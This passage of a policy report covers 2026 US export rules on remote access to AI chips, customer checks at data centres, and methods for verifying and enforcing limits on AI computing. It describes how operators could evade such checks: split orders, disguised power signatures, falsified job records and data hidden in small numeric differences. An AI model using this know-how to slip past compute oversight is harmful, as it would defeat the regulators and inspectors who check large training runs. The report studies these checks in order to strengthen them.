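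The owner or operator of a foreign data centre must obtain a licence if the centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to the companies covered. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer of the chips within the country, even though nobody has moved them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, with no exception for American companies' data centres abroad. BIS decides on applications case by case.

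Operators that were already providing such services when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they would have difficulty buying more chips. The transitional provision applies to "significant" volumes of computing but does not define "significant". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it is reasonable to assume the same figure of 12 million TPP.

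No licence is needed for computing that only serves a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The exception does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing the customer receives and what checks took place. Katten points out that the preamble seems to contradict the exception, because it says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. The exception is also difficult to apply in practice because it depends on what the chips are running, and an operator that rents out whole servers may have only the customer's word that 800 H100s are used solely to rank videos.

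The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to another analysis in the National Law Review (2026), the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will amount to a partial register of the chips in those five countries, similar to the one Malaysia is planning but held by BIS. Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for dealings among companies the government has already approved.

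The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It would not stop the Dublin company from renting its 800 chips in Texas. The 2024 proposal would at least have required an American provider to identify a foreign customer like this one.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, only the results of a calculation. It reached this conclusion in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

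The law firm WilmerHale doubts that BIS can now regulate cloud computing services without a new law. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have let it restrict access to chips through the cloud, but Congress has not passed it. That support suggests BIS may lack this power, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

BIS can reply that the new rule is mainly about goods. It requires a licence to ship chips to a certain kind of data centre, and American export law has often made permission depend on what the buyer will do with a product. That is harder to argue when the chips have been in a European building for two years and only the customer changes. BIS has to call this a transfer, although the operator keeps the chips. The rule also requires a licence for an existing service, but WilmerHale could not find in it which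 prohibition such a licence would lift.

An older control, in force since 17 November 2023, requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China or another restricted country. BIS now writes that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to such companies. In its view, the control also covers chips that such a company bought indirectly, and data centres where it was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing. BIS advises anyone who broke the control to report themselves.

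In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the older control applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. But until further notice, the guidance did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using their chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An operator that read the guidance could easily have concluded that its rental business was safe.

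Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access. The words "for an entity" can have the meaning BIS gives them, but a company that relied on the agency's published opinions about cloud services would have a good defence against a penalty for rentals in 2024. A challenge to the rule for future rentals seems less likely, because an operator that takes BIS to court will probably need the agency's goodwill for its next delivery of chips.

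### Renting 800 chips to a Chinese subsidiary

The Dublin company from the example above turns out to be a subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. At 15,832 TPP per chip, 800 H100s provide about 12.67 million TPP, which is above the trigger. The subsidiary's Irish registration makes no difference, nor does Europe's absence from the regions with added licensing. If the European firm and its chips are otherwise ordinary, its duties under American law depend on the timing and details of the contract.

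| Situation | Consequence under American export rules |
|---|---|
| The rental starts now, on chips already in the building | The firm needs a BIS licence before it provides the service |
| The rental began before 19 November 2026 | The firm must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| The firm orders 500 more chips during the rental | The supplier needs a licence to ship them if it knows of the rental |
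| The firm refuses to discuss its customers with the supplier | The supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use |
| The customer takes 757 chips, and no other covered company rents any | The total is about 11.98 million TPP, so the new rule requires no licence |
| The customer only ranks products for an online shop | The exception may apply, if the supplier reports to BIS |
| The firm owns 1,500 chips in total instead of 2,000 | The customer has 53% of the computing, so BIS's reading of the 2023 control may apply as well |

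If all 2,000 chips are in one data centre, the customer's 800 give it 40% of the computing power, which is below the older control's 50% mark. If those 800 were in a separate building, BIS might treat that building as the data centre and the customer as its only user. The firm would also have to watch its other customers. Most of the law firms describe access by "companies" in the plural, which suggests that all covered customers count together, although Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group.

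The order for 500 more chips shows how the rule puts pressure on operators. Even if the new chips are for a German hospital, the supplier needs a licence because the data centre also serves the Chinese subsidiary. An operator in this position may decide that keeping the subsidiary as a customer is not worth the trouble it causes for all the others.

The code of practice places no duties on the European firm, which is only the host. If the Dublin company releases a general-purpose model in Europe, that company has the duties under the AI Act. It would need about a year to reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 800 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The code gives the AI Office no right to ask the host about the rental during that year or afterwards. An official in Washington could ask a supplier for records about a customer of a European data centre that no American company owns.

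### Privacy and trade secrets

Customer checks involve passports, home addresses and ownership records, which criminals could steal and governments could misuse. The usual answer is to set a high threshold, so that only customers using a lot of computing power are checked. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $36,000 a day, so few private individuals would have to prove who they are. A high threshold works for the scheme that Egan and Heim propose but less well for the American rule, under which operators are expected to find out whether *any* of their customers have owners in the restricted countries. An operator may have to ask a customer with ten chips about its owners, even though those chips will hardly affect the total.

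Confidentiality is the greater worry for companies. The size and timing of an order can reveal when a developer plans to train its next model, and a statement of purpose can reveal more. The host may also be a competitor. Microsoft develops models and rents machines to OpenAI, and SpaceXAI develops models and shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic. A rule that makes hosts question their customers closely would give Microsoft and SpaceXAI a legal reason to ask about their rivals' plans.

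A law could reduce this problem by having the customer send sensitive answers directly to the authority and give the host only a reference number. The host would report the number of chips and the hours, which it already knows. Heim and colleagues similarly emphasise information that providers mostly hold already and that does not expose customers' data or code. The American rule instead sends information up the supply chain. A cloud firm has to satisfy its chip supplier that its checks are adequate, and the supplier has to be able to pass the information to BIS. A supplier such as Nvidia could therefore learn a good deal about its customers' businesses.

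Whoever holds the information has to protect it. Sastry and colleagues warned that a regulator's records would attract spies, and a list of every large AI customer in Europe would be of interest to intelligence services. Leaving the records with the operators avoids creating one central target, but the authority then cannot search across them.

### The cost to small providers

The law firm Katten recommends that operators screen customers and their owners, obtain statements about use, forbid resale to restricted companies, secure the right to audit and suspend customers, and track each group's computing across linked sites. Amazon and Microsoft already have export-control departments, while a cloud firm with 2,000 chips may have one lawyer. Holland & Knight, another law firm, calls the burden on the industry "significant", although firms that sell compliance advice have some reason to emphasise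 it.

The burden depends more on the number of customers than on the number of chips. A provider that rents all 2,000 of its H100s to three laboratories can check its customers in a few days. One with 4,000 small customers has much more work and probably much less to find. At the earlier price of $41,000 per chip, 2,000 H100s cost about $82 million, so even a provider this small can afford some paperwork, though a fixed cost is a greater burden for it than for Amazon. An authority could help by offering a standard form and a free search of company owners, and by accepting a simple declaration from customers renting fewer than, say, 100 chips.

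### Split orders and private data centres

A customer that wants to avoid attention can split its order. If the Shenzhen company rents 400 H100s from each of two unconnected providers, each provides about 6.3 million TPP and neither needs a licence. Even if both have properly checked who owns the customer, neither knows about the other's order.

American banks face a similar problem with cash. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime for a customer to split a transaction to avoid the report. A law on computing could forbid split orders in the same way, but somebody would still have to notice them. Providers would have to report to one authority, which could add up what a group of companies rents everywhere, and the reporting threshold would have to be well below the level at which a licence becomes necessary. The authority would have to handle more paperwork and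 store more confidential data. Splitting an order makes a single training run harder, since the chips are at different providers, but it makes little difference to a customer who only wants to run copies of a finished model.

Know-your-customer checks don't work when the user owns the machines. Meta uses its Prometheus site itself, so there is no separate provider to question it. Chinese companies that want to build their own sites abroad already need a licence for advanced American chips. Without one, they would have to smuggle the chips or buy from a maker such as Huawei. For other owners, the nearest equivalent to a customer check comes when the chips are sold, because the seller can ask who the buyer is and where the machines will go. After the sale, the authority has to question the owner directly. This is a large gap in any scheme that relies on compute providers, because at three of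 the five largest data centres the company that owns the chips is also one of the users.

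## Checking what the machines are running

If an authority asked Meta what it was doing at Prometheus, Meta could reply that the chips were running finished models for its users. An inspector could not tell by looking whether that was true, because chips training a new model look the same. Workload verification means checking such an answer without relying on the company's word.

The inspector distrusts the operator, who in turn has reason to refuse full access to the machines, because an inspector could use it to copy the weights of an unreleased model, the training data or a customer's files. The inspector therefore has to establish what the chips computed while seeing as little of this data as possible. Researchers usually study the hardest version of this problem, in which two rival states have signed a treaty and each inspects the other's data centres. A national authority inspecting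 a company on its own territory has an easier task, because it can demand documents and punish anyone who falsifies them.

Baker and colleagues, who consider the treaty case, divide the task into two questions: whether the operator has described its declared work truthfully, and whether it has also done undeclared work. The inspector needs both answers, because an operator could hand over flawless records of one training run and leave out another, or account for every hour of the year with jobs that never ran. Even with both answers, the inspector would have to judge whether the rules allowed the declared work, for instance by testing the declared model, and somebody would have to look for undeclared sites.

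### Accounting for chip-hours

In the simplest check for undeclared work, the inspector counts the chips at a site and multiplies by the hours in the period to get the total chip-hours available. The operator lists every job and the chip-hours it took. The inspector subtracts these from the total and works out whether the remainder would be enough for a training run that breaks the rules.

A site with 10,000 H100s supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7.0 million of them at 40% of peak speed, or 8% of the total. To rule one out, the inspector has to account for more than 92% of the year's hours, including the time when chips were idle. The required share rises with the size of the site:

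| Site | Chip-hours a year | Share to account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 8.76 million | 20% |
| 10,000 H100s | 87.6 million | 92% |
| 100,000 H100s | 876 million | 99.2% |
| Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100-equivalents) | 12.9 billion | 99.95% |

An inspector who accounted for only 92% of the hours at Colossus 2 could rule out undeclared runs only above about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 150 times the AI Act's threshold. The share of hours an inspector must account for also depends on the assumed training speed. A developer who trained in 8-bit arithmetic would need half as many hours, so an inspector at the site with 10,000 chips would have to account for 96% of the hours instead of 92%.

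Cloud companies already have most of the figures. IAPS describes an audit in which the provider works out each customer's compute from its allocation logs and bills, then checks that all the jobs add up to the hours billed. Because this is fairly invasive, the institute suggests limiting it to customers above a certain number of GPU-hours a quarter in countries with a high risk of prohibited use. Ansari considers billing records usable for oversight now, but notes that they do not cover companies that own their machines and that nobody adds them up across providers. The provider also produces these records itself, so an inspector who suspects the provider has to find out independently how many chips were active. Electricity meters on each server could show this, if seals and cameras protected them from tampering.

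Deciding how many hours a declared job should have taken is harder. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP and says that it took 35.1 million chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at 32% of their peak speed. If they could have managed 40%, the run needed only 28.1 million chip-hours, and the other 7.0 million would be just enough for an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP. But the developer may only have written inefficient software. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the type of work and the quality of the programming.

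They suggest three ways of dealing with this. The inspector can credit each job only with the hours an efficient operator would have needed, estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check that each hour's power readings match the declared job. The first method is the easiest to apply, but it leaves an honest, inefficient operator with hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues propose giving such an operator technical help, which they acknowledge would mean handing over technology. That might be acceptable between a regulator and a start-up, but it is hard to imagine between the United States and China. Estimating operations from power use avoids this problem but has others, because the energy a chip uses for each operation varies with the number format, the temperature and the chip's age.

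### Re-running samples of the declared work

The accounts are reliable only if the list of jobs is accurate, so the inspector has to check that those jobs took place. One way is to repeat parts of them. This approach comes from a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, who proposed that developers keep records of their training runs for an inspector to check later. His proposal builds on "proof-of-learning", a 2021 test by Jia and colleagues for showing that someone had trained a particular model.

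During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. It also keeps the code and data used between checkpoints. The inspector later picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, a computer that both sides trust loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. If the two are very close, that part of the record is probably genuine. To check inference, the computer repeats a random sample of answers. It can check a physics simulation in much the same way as a training run.

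The inspector need not repeat very much. If a fraction *p* of equally large records is false, and repeating a false record always exposes it, then the chance of finding at least one in *k* random samples is:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

At the site with 10,000 chips, an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP takes up 8% of the chip-hours. If the operator falsified the records for those hours, 36 samples would give the inspector a 95% chance of finding a false record. At a site with 100,000 chips, where the same run takes up 0.8%, the inspector would need about 370 samples for the same chance. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or a month on 100 dedicated H100s.

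Neither the inspector nor the operator would want the other to control these chips alone. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" that the two guard together. The inspector supplies and runs the machines, so the operator can't interfere with the test. The operator controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, checks people as they leave and lets only a little information out, perhaps just whether the record passed. At a site with rented chips, both the company renting them out and its customer would have to cooperate. At Abilene, for example, Oracle can say how many hours OpenAI used, but the checkpoints and data belong to OpenAI.

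Repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same numbers, because chips round their results and adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A check therefore has to allow for small differences without accepting false results. In some training experiments, the random differences were small compared with those caused by a false record. Inference is easier to repeat exactly if the developer records the hardware, software and settings used.

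More fundamentally, a record might pass the test even though the developer did not train the model that way. Baker and colleagues propose other checks, such as whether training began from random weights, whether the data came in a random order, and whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data best. Choi and colleagues tested some of these in 2023, on a limited scale. Developers cannot fix a random order in advance when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in many forms of reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, because developers now rely heavily on such methods. Nobody has proved that the checks rule out every kind of false record, and more experiments can only increase confidence that they do.

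### Recording traffic at the edge of the cluster

An operator that secretly trains a model in an isolated data centre will probably want to get the model, or something it has produced, out of the building. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a way to record all data entering or leaving an AI cluster without giving that data to the inspector.

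A device on each outside connection computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short fingerprint of the data. Anyone who has the data can compute the same hash, but in practice nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The device sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and asks the operator to send the corresponding data to a secure facility. A computer there checks that the data match the hashes, then runs the declared model on the recorded input to see whether it produces the recorded output. If the operator has altered the data, the hashes will not match. If an undeclared program produced the recorded output, the declared model will probably produce a different one.

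The design does not require both sides to trust any one processor. The hashes travel to the inspector through an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. When the device needs random numbers, each side supplies half of the inputs, so neither can choose the result. The device also standardises the timing and technical labels of the traffic, which makes it harder to hide messages there.

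The device only makes it difficult to send large results out of the cluster. It does not detect undeclared work inside the cluster or limit what people can send in. Somebody else has to make sure that the building has no other connection, repeat the declared work, decide whether the rules allow it and look for undeclared clusters. This division of labour is reasonable, but the device would be of little use by itself. It would hinder the removal of a stolen or secretly trained model, which is a very large file, but the answer to a scientific question may fit into a sentence, and Cankaya and colleagues concede that they can't prevent every tiny message.

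The paper considers the model's answers the largest remaining gap. If an inspector who repeats a calculation has to accept small differences in the result, those differences could carry hidden data. The paper's worst-case estimate for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs is about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close the gap. The paper cites software that DeepSeek published in 2026 as evidence that a leading model can give reproducible answers without much loss of speed.

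Nobody has built the device yet. The paper describes a software simulation that ran at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, some 2,500 times as much. It argues that existing network equipment can handle that speed, and that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. If that estimate is right, a government could test the idea quite cheaply.

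Recording the traffic between the chips inside the cluster would reveal much more about the work. But Baker and colleagues estimate that a recorder on one of these links would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples. Nobody yet knows how to show from such samples that the cluster ran only the declared program. Recorders on the fastest links would also require chipmakers to redesign some of their most advanced components.

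### Limiting the links between groups of chips

If an owner says their site will only run finished models, the inspector could make large training runs there impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. Their example is a group of 128 chips whose outside connection is fast enough for text but too slow for the updates that chips exchange in training.

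Training produces far more traffic than inference. In ordinary training of a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, the groups would have to exchange an update of about 200 gigabytes at every step. For inference, Cankaya and colleagues assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second and that a chatbot service wraps each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. At that rate, a group of 128 chips would send out about 51 megabytes a second. A connection with just that capacity would take more than an hour to carry one training update, while a training step normally takes about a second. A single group could still train a model by itself, but 128 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

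With this method, the inspector does not need to see any code, weights or customer data. But somebody has to check the cables and make sure they stay as they are. Scher and Thiergart consider the method especially promising and think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

The gap between training and inference traffic will probably narrow, though. Developers are learning to train models with much less communication between groups of chips, so an inspector might have to keep lowering the limit until it interfered with inference. A service that produces video would need a faster connection than one that produces text. Owners would also lose the freedom to switch their chips between training and inference as demand changes, which is worth a lot of money to a company like Meta. They might accept the limit under a treaty that bans large training runs, but they would be unlikely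 to accept it as part of ordinary regulation.

### Measuring power

When many chips train a model together, each training step has two phases. The chips draw a lot of power while they all calculate at once, and less while they exchange their results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference usually has no steady cycle, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply could reveal the difference.

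They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power readings. For each test, they generated 200 five-minute recordings of a data centre dominated by one large training run and 200 of one dominated by inference. Both sets also included several smaller training jobs. Their program cuts each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then searches for a rhythm that stands out and changes only slowly from one piece to the next. Researchers developed this technique for sonar and later used it to search for gravitational waves.

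The team set the program's threshold so that it would raise a false alarm on 1% of the recordings without the large training run. When the operator did not try to hide anything, the program detected at least 96% of the training runs, provided the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter, which records consumption every quarter of an hour, would therefore be useless.

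A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. The researchers therefore combined the results over a whole day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. They then tested several ways of concealing training. In the hardest case, the program missed up to 73% of single five-minute recordings but caught 87% of the training runs within a day, about half of those in the first hour. Longer recording would have caught almost none of the rest. In an experiment with a small language model, this method of concealment required 93% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

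All the detection rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. The training part uses figures from published measurements of data centres and GPUs. The researchers built the inference part from what is known about how such services schedule work, and have not compared it with measured data. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, an honest operator will face more false alarms. Bulk inference jobs and some non-AI programs can have a similar rhythm. The hardware can too. On a real Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the team measured a slow oscillation caused by the chip's own power management. The false-alarm rates that Ansari found missing in April 2026 now exist, but so far only for simulations and not for a real building.

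The method also does not measure how large a training run is or whether anyone has declared it. At Abilene, where OpenAI may train models openly, a meter could raise an alarm every day without giving the inspector any new information. It would be more useful at a site whose owner has declared only inference. Even there, an alarm would justify further questions but would not prove a violation.

Sensors closer to the chips give a clearer signal. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current supplied to real GPUs while they were idle, training or running inference. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures the current in a cable from the outside. His program learned only the pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of prohibited training, including those he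 had tried to disguise. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but going from Kimpson's experiment to a data centre would be a large step. If 10,000 chips each had a sensor with the same false alarm rate, the inspector would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the program can later miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong. Somebody would have to supervise the recording, and presumably repeat it whenever the operator changed its software or hardware.

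Cloud companies could instead use the readings they already collect from their own machines, such as power, network traffic and memory use. Ansari reports that programs trained on such data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to evade detection. According to Kimpson and colleagues, Rahman and Tajdari achieved 98.2% in 2026 with sensors inside the chips, but only 43% to 87% for the hardest workloads when they disguised the work. The inspector also has to trust the operator to pass on the readings unaltered. An external meter is less convenient, but the inspector can own it and take the readings directly.

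### Monitoring built into the hardware

A chip could also record its own work. In Baker and colleagues' version, the chip checks at start-up that it is running approved system software. For each job, this software records which program, model and data the chip used, and signs the record with a secret key inside the chip. It also counts the records, so the operator cannot delete one unnoticed. The inspector collects the signed records and adds up their chip-hours. The operator can also encrypt its models and data so that only an agreed program, running on specific protected hardware, can decrypt them. That program reveals only whether the models and data comply with the rules.

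This would give an inspector the most precise view, since they would not have to guess the work from power use or traffic. Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced chips that can shield data while computing with it, a technology called confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. There is also a limited open-source program for signing records of AI work.

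The weakness is that the operator has the chip and, with enough time and equipment, may be able to extract the key or replace the software. Such security features have a poor record. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student broke a certified security module from Intel with an ordinary laptop. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. A flaw in the circuits usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In a treaty between rivals, one side might also suspect the other's chipmaker of building in a secret way round the checks.

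A simpler alternative is a meter inside the chip that counts operations. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, but its makers intended them for finding faults in software, not for resisting a dishonest owner. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie for small security circuits all over the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The problem is how long this would take. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years until enough chips have it.

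Other designers would put a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would observe all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip, and compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much such a processor would slow the chip down. Some versions could also stop the chip from running prohibited work, which raises questions beyond monitoring.

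### Six layers

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers of verification. Three of the layers are technical:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data chips exchange
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, combined with chip-hour accounting and the re-running of declared work

The other three depend on people:

- whistleblower programmes
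- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer is meant to be enough by itself to answer every question about a country's AI computing. The sensor layer therefore includes re-running declared work, because power readings can show that an operator has done more work than it declared but are poor evidence that a declared model came from the declared data. All the technical layers also need a way to find chips outside the known sites, such as tracking them from the factory.

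Several layers are useful because they fail in different ways. Chip features give the most detail but depend on the manufacturer. Inspectors can add sensors and recorders to existing chips, and both sides can take apart and examine these simple devices, but the results are less precise. Programmes that rely on people need no new technology, but a government could confine a secret project to a few loyal employees. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would catch it.

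The layers will never be fully independent, because the same government may control the building, the chipmaker and the staff. But Baker and colleagues argue that the layers can strengthen one another. To get round the technical layers, a state needs people who can alter chips, install equipment or falsify records, and any of them might talk. Hundreds of people work on a leading model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to the first Gemini models. Most of them would know nothing about a secret project, though, and fewer people may be able to reveal one as AI takes over more engineering work.

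One proposal to help whistleblowers is for companies to regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors control. If everyone has to go, a visit does not single anybody out. Conversations there would cover only agreed topics, so that employees could report a violation without revealing trade secrets.

More layers of verification help only if they cover different gaps, because a state that wants to break the rules will look for what inspectors are worst at checking. If five methods all confirm that the declared work is genuine but none can detect undeclared work, the state can leave the prohibited run out of its declaration.

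Six layers would also cost a great deal. Precise accounts might require millions of sensors or recorders, one for each chip, though one for each rack would be enough if the inspector accepted larger errors. Inspectors who control the monitoring equipment in a rival's data centres could also use it for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues would therefore let both sides examine the equipment and restrict what it can transmit.

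### How ready the methods are

Some of these methods already work in ordinary business, while others are only diagrams in a research paper.

| Method | Question it helps to answer | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour accounts from billing records | Is there undeclared work? | Records in use by cloud companies |
| Chip-hour accounts that do not rely on the operator | Is there undeclared work? | On paper |
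| Re-running samples of declared work | Is the declared work genuine? | Small experiments; the trusted cluster is on paper |
| Hashing traffic at the outside connection | Both | On paper, with a slow software simulation |
| Recording traffic between chips | Both | On paper |
| Power meter for a whole facility | Is there undeclared training? | In simulation |
| Current sensor near the GPU | Is there undeclared training? | Laboratory prototype |
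| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | Is there undeclared training? | On paper, using mostly existing technology |
| Signed records from the chip | Both | Some parts in use; complete system on paper |
| Secure meters and guarantee processors | Both | On paper |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Both | In use in other fields |

Ansari observes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research. The most visible progress since then has been in measuring power. The next useful experiment would be to put a fast power meter on a real data centre and compare its readings with a reliable list of the jobs it ran. A government that owns a public supercomputer could do this without passing a law.

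Scher and Thiergart also point out that access can often substitute for technology. A national authority could send an engineer to look at the software that assigns jobs to chips, compare its logs with electricity readings and invoices, and question the people who ran the largest jobs. The operator would have to reveal more than under the cryptographic schemes, but the engineer could be under a duty of secrecy, as a tax inspector or financial auditor is. Such an audit would probably be convincing enough for a company with 10,000 chips and a licence it could lose. It would be much less convincing at a site like Colossus 2, where an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP could fall within the margin of error, or in a country whose government had helped to falsify the logs.

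## Restricting or stopping computing, and deciding who may do it

Suppose an authority audits the European cloud firm with 2,000 H100s and finds that the Dublin company has been training a model on its 800 chips for five months, although it had declared only a customer service. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could have performed about 4 × 10^24 operations in that time. The authority's possible responses range from sending a letter to cutting off the building's electricity, and most of the useful ones fall between these.

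### Six measures, from a letter to a shutdown

The table lists the measures roughly from mildest to most severe. The speeds are estimates of how soon each measure would take effect after the authority decided to use it.

| Measure | Legal power needed | Who acts | Speed | Harm to uninvolved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for explanation | A right to demand information, with fines for false answers | The authority writes to the operator or customer | Days to weeks | None |
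| Condition on a licence | A law that requires a licence | The authority sets it and the operator complies | Weeks | Slight, mostly higher prices |
| Cap on use | A power to limit one customer's computing | The operator changes the customer's allocation | Hours | The customer's own users may get slower service |
| Suspension of a customer | A power to order it, or a clause in the contract | The operator blocks the account | Minutes | The customer's own users lose their service |
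| Denial of new chips | Control of exports or sales | The chip seller | Months or years | The operator's other customers wait for machines |
| Shutdown | An emergency law, a court order or a treaty | The operator or the electricity company | Minutes to hours | Everyone who depends on the site loses service |

Governments already have some of these powers. The US Commerce Department can refuse an export licence or attach conditions to it, for example under the rule of November 2026. The European Commission can restrict a model on the EU market, but this power does not extend to the data centre itself. American rules since 2023 rely on reports and export licences, so the US government would probably need a new law to switch off a domestic data centre.

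An authority can cap the number of chips a company uses at once or the total chip-hours it uses. If the authority lets the Dublin company use only 400 chips, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes two years instead of one, but the company can still finish it. A cap on chip-hours limits the total amount of computing. A cap of about 700,000 chip-hours would allow a run of 10^24 FLOP, and 800 chips would reach it in 37 days. A company that only serves users would reach it just as quickly, so the authority has to know what the chips are doing before it can set a fair cap.

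The harm from a suspension also depends on what the chips are being used for. A developer can save a checkpoint, stop training and continue weeks later. Leaving 800 chips idle costs the developer about $38,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour, but nobody outside the company notices. If the same chips are running a finished model for a hospital, the hospital loses its service at once.

A shutdown affects every user of a site. If an authority turned off Colossus 2 because it suspected one of the site's three users, it would also stop the other two. At the same price per chip-hour, the lost computing would be worth about $71 million a day.

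Large sites leave the authority little time to decide whether to intervene. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a month for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which is long enough for the authority to send a letter, receive a reply and perhaps go to court. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in under five hours. The main attraction of hardware that blocks prohibited work from starting is that it doesn't depend on the authority acting in time.

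### Chips that need permission to run

Some engineers have proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence, much as some software stops when a subscription ends. Ansari describes a version that Petrie designed. The manufacturer fixes a public key in the chip so that the chip can recognise the licence issuer's signature. The chip generates a random number, and the issuer signs a licence for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. Each licence allows a limited amount of computation. When that runs out, small security blocks all over the chip cut off circuits it needs.

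An allowance of 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% of peak speed. That is far below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, but 10,000 chips with the same allowance could reach it together. The issuer therefore has to know which chips belong to the same project. It also has to know what they are used for, because a chip uses up its allowance whether it is training a model or running one for a hospital.

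Somebody also has to decide how long a licence lasts. If the issuer discovers a violation on the second day of a month-long licence, the chips can keep working for another four weeks. With a one-hour licence, the issuer can stop them within an hour by refusing to renew it, but everyone else's chips will also stop if the issuer's computers fail and cannot renew their licences.

Another approach is to limit which chips can work together. Scher and Thiergart write that a guarantee processor could enforce this limit, and that its enclosure could destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering. As with slow cables between groups of chips, the limit would become less effective as developers learned to train with less communication.

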